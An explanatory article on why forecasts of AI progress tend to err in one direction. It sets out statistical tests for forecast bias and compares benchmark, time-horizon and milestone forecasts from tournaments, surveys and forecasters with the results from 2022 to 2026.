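# Why forecasts of AI progress keep missing in the same direction

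## What a directional error is and how to detect one

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of how well AI systems will do a task on a given date, or of when they will first be able to do it. A set of forecasts has a directional error, or bias, if its misses tend to fall on the same side of the actual outcome.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants with a strong record in earlier tournaments had given this a 2.3% probability of happening by then, and specialists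 in the field had given it 8.6%.

We can't tell from a single event whether a forecaster was biased or unlucky, because someone who gives an event a probability of 2.3% has not ruled it out. Both groups may have been biased, but to find out we need many forecasts and a way of testing them together.

### What people forecast, and who does it

The olympiad forecast was a probability that an event would happen. Other forecasts give a single number, such as the best AI system's score on some test at the end of next year, or a date for a milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A full distribution carries the most information because it spreads the forecaster's probability over all the possible values, but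 people usually state only a few points of it. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of software task that the best AI system would complete with a 50% success rate at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours of human work, her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, so she gave a 60% chance that the answer would lie between about 15 and 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

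A forecast underestimated AI progress if a score came in higher than predicted or a milestone arrived earlier, and overestimated it if the score was lower or the milestone later. Because a higher number means faster progress on some questions and slower progress on others, anyone who pools them has to put them in the same direction first. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reversed the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress.

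Most of the forecasts come from four groups. AI researchers answer occasional large surveys about when machines will reach given abilities. Superforecasters are people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Online crowds post estimates on sites such as Metaculus, which combines them into one figure, or trade on prediction markets. Company leaders also offer dates, and Sarma and colleagues note that some at the leading laboratories put artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) one to four years away. Some projects put the same questions to several groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

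### Benchmarks and time horizons

Many checkable forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. This is called saturation, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. So a forecast for four years ahead may be about a score that has stopped rising by then.

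The time horizon has no such built-in maximum. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of the successful attempts. It runs an AI system six times on each task. Then it fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

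ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

α is the system's ability, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, so t is shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives 4 minutes as the 50% horizon of GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. This figure describes the difficulty of the task, not how long GPT-4 works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't imply an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks of roughly that length and never solved another third.

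People check time-horizon forecasts against measurements that are themselves estimates, and sometimes poor ones. By March 2026 Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already been measured at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had, and in November 2026 it added much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons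 by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal ratios also don't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Bias, scatter and overconfidence

When a group forecasts many scores, the error on each is the outcome minus the forecast. Bias is the average of these errors, and scatter is how widely they spread around that average. Errors of +10, −10, +10 and −10 points average zero, so a group with those errors has scatter but no bias. A group that is 10 points too low every time has only bias. The average squared error is 100 in both cases, so you can't tell from an accuracy figure alone whether a group is biased. The second group could correct its next forecast by adding 10 points, but the first would need better information.

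Overconfident forecasters state ranges that are too narrow. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) explains that a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the outcomes, and that an overconfident forecaster's intervals contain fewer. Suppose the interval was 58 to 62, with a midpoint of 60, and the score came in at 66. The narrow interval makes the miss look extreme, even if six points is an ordinary error for this forecaster and the next score may fall just as far below the midpoint. Overconfidence therefore doesn't make errors fall mostly on one side. Wide intervals, meanwhile, can hide a bias, because every outcome may fall inside its interval and still lie in the upper half.

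### Tests for direction

The simplest test uses only the forecasts' medians. A forecaster considers an outcome equally likely to land above or below the median, so about half of all outcomes should land above their medians. The test compares the share that did with what coin tosses would produce. Chance alone would put 15 or more of 20 unrelated outcomes above their medians about 2% of the time. The test ignores the width of the intervals, which is a strength here, but it also ignores the size of the misses.

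When a forecaster gave a full distribution, we can calculate the share of the probability that lay below the actual outcome, which statisticians call the probability integral transform. A value of 0.5 means the outcome fell at the forecaster's median, and 0.9 means the forecaster had put 90% of the probability on lower values. If the stated probabilities are right, these values should spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a tenth of the outcomes in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. On a chart of the values, bias appears as a pile toward one end. Bosse and colleagues and the review *Forecasting* (2020) both explain that overconfidence produces a U shape, with too many outcomes at both ends, and that intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

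An even spread is some reassurance, but it can hide errors in opposite directions. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) classes it as a weak form of reliability and recommends further checks. In the Metaculus tournament, for example, Prieto found no departure from an even spread when pooling all the questions, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and numbers of papers, and these errors cancelled out.

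The regression test fits a straight line through the pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = a + b × forecast

If forecasts are unbiased at every level, a is 0 and b is 1. The bias depends on both numbers, because the average error at a forecast of f is a + (b − 1)f. If a is 5 and b is 1, outcomes average 5 points above forecasts at every level. If b is below 1, outcomes rise less steeply than forecasts do. Economists have long used this test. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied it to quarterly surveys of American forecasters going back to 1968 and found that the forecasters had strongly tended to underestimate inflation.

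Tournaments usually grade probabilities with the Brier score instead. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. But squaring removes the sign, so a forecast of 30% for an event that happened scores 0.49, the same as a forecast of 70% for an event that did not. To tell whether forecasts were too high or too low overall, one has to average the unsquared differences, result minus probability.

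### A worked example

Here are five invented forecasts of benchmark scores. Each is a bell curve with the median and standard deviation shown, and the last column is the probability of a score of 60 or more under that curve.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Standard deviation | Outcome | Position | Probability of 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 55 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
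| C | 60 | 10 | 75 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| D | 70 | 10 | 65 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| E | 80 | 5 | 90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Four of the five outcomes lie above the median. A fair coin gives four or more heads in five tosses 19% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a directional error.

The outcome for A is one standard deviation above the median, which gives it a position of 0.84, because 84% of a bell curve lies below that point. The five positions average 0.75, where an unbiased forecaster's would average 0.5. The average of five evenly distributed numbers would be that far from 0.5, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Prieto used a more general check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the largest gap between the observed positions and an even spread. Only one of the five positions (20%) lies below 0.69, where an even spread would put 69% of them, so the gap is 0.49. With five forecasts,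 the gap would have to exceed 0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The forecasts average 60 and the outcomes 67. Regressing outcomes on forecasts gives the line outcome = a + b × forecast, with b = 0.9 and a = 67 − 0.9 × 60 = 13. The line is 9 points above the forecast at 40 and 5 points above it at 80. The standard errors are about 17 for a and 0.27 for b, so these data are quite compatible with a = 0 and b = 1.

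C, D and E reached 60, and A and B did not. The squared gaps between probability and result add up to 0.30, giving an average, or Brier score, of 0.06, which looks excellent. If we reflect every outcome to the other side of its median, so that, for example, A scores 30 instead of 50 and C scores 45 instead of 75, the forecaster is too high four times out of five, but the Brier score is still 0.06. The average of result minus probability changes from about +0.10 to −0.10.

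All the measures that show the direction of the errors suggest that the forecasts were too slow, but five forecasts with an average miss of 7 points are too few for any of these measures to be conclusive.

### Low probabilities for events that happened

An evaluator who collects only events that happened will find that every forecaster, even an unbiased one, underestimated them, because any probability below 100% looks too low once the event has happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, makes the same point about supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, since no one predicts negative sales, so those forecasts must all look too high.

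*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) measured how badly judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can mislead. The study simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster had all the information available in advance, and a second added 2.5 to each of the first's forecasts, which is an enormous bias on that scale. Over all the cases, the well-informed forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the biased one's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the biased forecaster did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. In this setup, the well-informed forecasts for cases that turned out at 2 averaged only about 0.67. Those forecasts were still sound, because outcomes that high are partly luck that no one could have foreseen.

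To detect a directional error, an evaluator can group events by the probability they were given rather than by whether they happened. The evaluator takes all the events given a probability of, say, 10% or less, adds up the probabilities, and compares the total with the number of events that occurred. If a forecaster gave 5% to each of 20 events, the expected number is one. Four or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the events were independent, but AI milestones seldom are. The comparison requires the full list of 20, including the events that did not happen.

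How strongly the olympiad result counts against the superforecasters depends on how many other unlikely events they had assessed. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. If the superforecasters had correctly given 2.3% to one event in each of 38 unrelated questions, there would have been a 59% chance of at least one of those events occurring. The actual questions were more varied, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that many concerned low-probability events, and that those did not occur. The gold medal is better evidence for comparing the superforecasters with the specialists. The specialists had given it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so it favors the specialists' forecast by that factor, even though both probabilities were low.

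## Benchmark forecasts compared with results

### Metaculus questions, 2019 to 2023

The earliest forecasts show no tendency to underestimate progress. In late 2019 and early 2020, some of Metaculus's best forecasters and some AI safety experts answered questions about AI on a separate part of the site. Of these questions, 34 had resolved by 2023. Prieto found no bias in the answers to either the 23 yes-or-no questions or the 11 numerical ones, though there were too few to analyze benchmark questions separately. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions had found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to overestimate progress.

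The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the larger tournament, in which Prieto found that forecasts erred in one direction on benchmarks and in the other on computing power and paper counts. The tournament offered prize money for 111 questions, with answers due between six months and more than six years later. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved clearly. A fourth group of questions covered economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies. Forecasts of these were slightly too high, but chance could easily explain the error.

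Chance is a poor explanation for the contrast between benchmarks and the other three groups. In Prieto's regression, each of those groups differed from benchmarks with a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference. It is less clear how much the contrast has to do with AI, because some of the computing questions were about the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers on a subject over six months may also depend mainly on when conferences are held.

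The crowd also did poorly on these questions in general. About 30% of its forecasts scored worse than a flat distribution over the permitted range. Its average log score, which is higher when forecasts put more probability close to the outcome, was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. When the crowd's median forecast was too high, the outcome usually fell below the crowd's 10th percentile as well. So the low benchmark forecasts came from a crowd that made large errors in both directions.

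### Steinhardt's contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two measured video recognition and how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy.

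When the forecasts were made, the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecast for video recognition was much closer, at 73.0% compared with a result of 75.3%. The forecasters were too optimistic about recognition of altered pictures, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

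The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low only because Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on June 30, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had announced Minerva a day later, the forecast would have been roughly 6 points too high. The forecasts for later years were too low regardless of that timing. The same forecasters expected 21% in June 2023 and 52% in June 2025, but the score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

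Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had just done a poor job. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Samotsvety used software without that limit, and the 2022 result of 50.3% was still around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had entered the contest, thought it very likely that the 2022 result would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

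Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025. At least one person told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

After the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts on July 17, 2022, giving distributions for the June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results and with other people's forecasts. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same date were nearly identical but predicted slightly more progress, and they were slightly more accurate. The Hypermind forecasters had until mid-August and could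 have read Steinhardt's reasoning. Their range for MATH contained the result, but the MMLU result was far above their whole distribution. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% in July, when Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

Metaculus forecasters had the same public information as Hypermind's, except for the last month of it, and did not make Hypermind's error on MMLU. This is good evidence that the error was avoidable. It is weaker evidence that Metaculus is generally unbiased on benchmarks, because it rests on two scores.

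Steinhardt had also listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, including better prompting and training on more mathematical text, and he thought it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 18. He had expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, but most did, and he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. The list alone would therefore have given too low a forecast. He had also looked at the overall trend, and his final median was slightly above the result.

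### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Minerva appeared during the XPT, which collected forecasts between June and October 2022. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, only about 5 points above the score Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt thinks some of them may have run out of time to take it into account. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage, when the specialists' median was 80%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

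In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Four were about AI achievements, including the olympiad gold medal. QuALITY, the third benchmark in the table, tests comprehension of long texts.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
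| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we read the three benchmark figures as the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, unbiased forecasters would average about 50% over many such questions. On these three, the specialists averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress in every row, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

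All four outcomes, however, depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong on all four. The specialists' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the specialists' favor, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent.

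Across the tournament as a whole, specialists were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters on questions in their own fields. The participants who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in climate technology, in the same months and under the same incentives, so they were not generally pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tons and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

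Across all 38 questions, individual participants, whether superforecasters or specialists, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which was enough for weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The result therefore does not mean that people should have assumed no change in AI, since that rule always underestimates future scores on a benchmark where scores are rising.

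Sarma and colleagues conclude from Steinhardt's contests that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The XPT results fit the conclusion about superforecasters. The claim that researchers improved is doubtful, because no one systematically collected their forecasts in the first year, and Steinhardt based his low opinion of them on hallway conversations. The specialists he praised a year later were XPT participants who had written down numbers with some money at stake. He suggests that they did better because they made more effort and because experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right.

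### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025 is the best counterexample to the claim that forecasters always underestimate progress on benchmarks. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its monthly newsletter and posts on X. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

In the table, the figures in brackets are the best scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. A plus sign in the last column means that progress was faster than forecast.

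| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
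| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |

RE-Bench reports scores not as percentages but on a scale where 0 is the performance of the code that the AI system starts with and 1 is the performance of a solution by human experts.

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, one predicted too much progress and two predicted too little. The 80% intervals people gave were also about the right width on most questions. The result fell within 87% of the intervals on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench.

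Some of these results are uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the seven problems. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were not tested, but Epoch AI thinks they might have done better, which would mean the forecast underestimated progress. On OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. OSWorld's developers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores from the start and end of the year are not strictly comparable.

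The FrontierMath median was accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the o3 announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterward. The second group had seen scores jump from 2% to around 24% within weeks of the benchmark's release, which led them to expect slightly too much.

The forecasters' written rationales help explain their largest underestimate, on Cybench, and their largest overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified. Several people who expected little progress on Cybench argued that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, people argued that companies competed heavily on the benchmark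 and that scores usually climb quickly to the maximum once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI considers those arguments broadly correct and found no clear reason why the score stopped near 81%.

Most respondents (73%) had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and they were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. These respondents forecast the five benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected such machines later, so the survey gives little evidence that people who expect fast progress make better benchmark forecasts. Respondents as a whole underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about AI.

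A smaller group of forecasters made a much larger error, predicting faster progress than occurred. Early in 2025, the median forecast from 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%. The result was 25 points lower and fell below their 25th percentile of 52%. A later estimate from 22 forecasters on the same question was 42.4%, but by then they had seen more of the year's results.

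### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers reward accuracy. On questions with a numerical answer, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The scoring rule, like the Brier score, rewards panelists for reporting what they believe. It penalizes a median that is 10 points too low exactly as much as one that is 10 points too high, so panelists gain nothing by being cautious.

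In the first survey, panelists forecast the best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. They knew the record was 19%. The public's median forecasts for the three dates were 27%, 38% and 50%. The experts' median for 2030 was 75%, and superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts'.

The public's forecast for 2025 proved wrong almost immediately, when Gemini 2.5 scored about 29% in August. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The score had therefore passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more in 2030. Todd had forecast 97%.

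On June 12, 2026, the benchmark's developers corrected errors in 42% of the problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records. LEAP's question is about the original problems, and its rules call for a test on the original set if the developers change it. A score from September 2026 presumably comes from the corrected set, so the question could resolve on a lower number. The 40.7% at the end of 2025 may also understate what AI systems could do, because a system that solved a problem correctly would have got no credit where the answer key was wrong. The AI Digest median accurately forecast the published score, but it may have been too low as a forecast of mathematical ability.

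The second LEAP benchmark is the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the experts' median forecast was a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the experts' median for the end of 2030. The superforecasters' forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

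This looks like one of the worst misses in the record, but the test was very small. A reader commenting on the institute's report pointed out that the hard section then had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the top four systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to two problems. A system with a 14% chance of solving each of 15 unrelated problems would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The chance is higher when the question counts the best of many systems. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight of 15 and much harder to attribute to luck. The institute uses the lower figure, 33%, and says the question will resolve at that level or higher even if later sets of problems are harder.

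In their third forecast, made between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

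That measurement passed the public's median and came within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. The forecasts will prove too low unless progress almost stops. Cotra's January forecast of the 50% horizon also looked too low by March. Todd had predicted about 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track. In this survey, the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Their median date for the 80% horizon to reach eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

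### Errors by group and year

The table below lists the errors in order of result date. They are in percentage points unless otherwise noted, and a plus sign again means the forecast was too slow.

| Result | Group | Forecast made | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | MATH +37.6, MMLU +10.4, video +2.3, altered pictures −3.8 |
| June 2023 | Hypermind forecasters | 2022 | MMLU about +14 |
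| June 2023 | Steinhardt | 2022 | MATH slightly negative, MMLU slightly positive |
| 2024–25 | XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Too slow on all four AI outcomes (average probability 9.7%) |
| 2024–25 | XPT specialists | 2022 | Too slow on all four AI outcomes (average probability 24.6%) |
| End of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Cybench +20, OSWorld +12.6, FrontierMath +0.7, SWE-bench Verified −7.1 |
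| End of 2025 | Small Metaculus crowd | Early 2025 | FrontierMath −25 |
| End of 2025 | LEAP public | Mid-2025 | FrontierMath +14 |
| 2026, still open | LEAP experts | Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro at least +19 |
| 2026, still open | LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | 80% time horizon −0.3 hours by May |
| 2026, still open | LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | 80% time horizon −0.4 hours by May |
| 2026, still open | LEAP public | Spring 2026 | 80% time horizon +0.1 hours by May |

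The errors are weak evidence that forecasters improved between 2022 and 2025. The four Hypermind errors of 2022 average +11.6 points, and the four AI Digest errors in percentage points average +6.6. But without MATH, whose result depended on a single day, the 2022 average falls to +3.0. The two sets of forecasts also came from different people and covered different benchmarks.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable when everyone answered the same question at about the same time. In three such comparisons, the group that expected more progress was closer to what happened. Metaculus forecasters predicted MMLU results more accurately than Hypermind's in 2022, and the XPT specialists underestimated progress by less than the superforecasters did. LEAP's experts and the public both forecast the FrontierMath score for 2030, and the experts' forecast was 25 points closer to the 94% score of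 September 2026. The FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 are the exception, because the 15 Metaculus forecasters expected a much higher score than the AI Digest respondents did and were much further from the result.

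## Forecasts of milestone dates and economic effects compared with results

People forecast when machines would match human intelligence long before they forecast benchmark scores, and the best-known early forecasts set dates that were much too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

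Most other computer scientists were much more cautious than Simon and Minsky. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. One percent said 10 years, 17% said 20, 19% said 50, and 25% said more than 50. (The published shares add up to only 62%.)

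Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Nearly two thirds fell outside that range, though people often cite the finding as evidence that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. The predictions were public statements that volunteers happened to find, the people who made them meant different things by human-level AI, and many of the predicted dates were still in the future. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, later traced that result to a spreadsheet error.

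Survey respondents vary much more in how far ahead they place such milestones. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, organizers asked 123 participants how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 7% said within 25 years, 41% said more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. Müller and Bostrom's survey, in 2012 and 2013, had a median of 2040, about 27 years ahead. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 put a similar milestone 45 years ahead.

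### AI researchers' forecasts since 2016

AI Impacts ran that 2016 survey and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The table adds Müller and Bostrom's survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 10% chance | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 |
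| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts asked about a harder test, whether machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When its 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116 instead of 2047. No machine passes the harder test yet, so we can't say whether the 50% dates are too early or too late. The date by which the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance of success has passed without it, which should happen nine times out of ten if such forecasts are well calibrated.

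The respondents may not be typical of the field. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of the about 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 responded. But the organizers kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, and only about one respondent in ten had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people.

Forecasts of narrower tasks are easier to check. The 2016 survey's dates below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018).

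| Task | Survey | Year with a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2016 | About 2022 | No robot had shown this by 2022 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
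| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best human score was 90 |
| Fine-tune a language model from a one-sentence description | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | By the end of 2025 AI systems beat the human reference score on similar problems in RE-Bench |

The forecast dates for translation and essays were slightly too late, the date for laundry was too early, and the Putnam date was about 25 years too late. The researchers were forecasting when each task would become feasible, which the survey defined as one of the best-resourced laboratories being able to do it within a year if it chose to. It is easier to show that one of these forecasts was too late than that it was too early, because an AI system that does a task proves it feasible, but the lack of such a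 system doesn't prove it infeasible.

By 2022 and 2023, researchers thought many of the 2016 dates had been too early. Respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey. Some of these changes may have been mistakes, because the organizers kept every old task on the list even if AI could already do it. Between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year.

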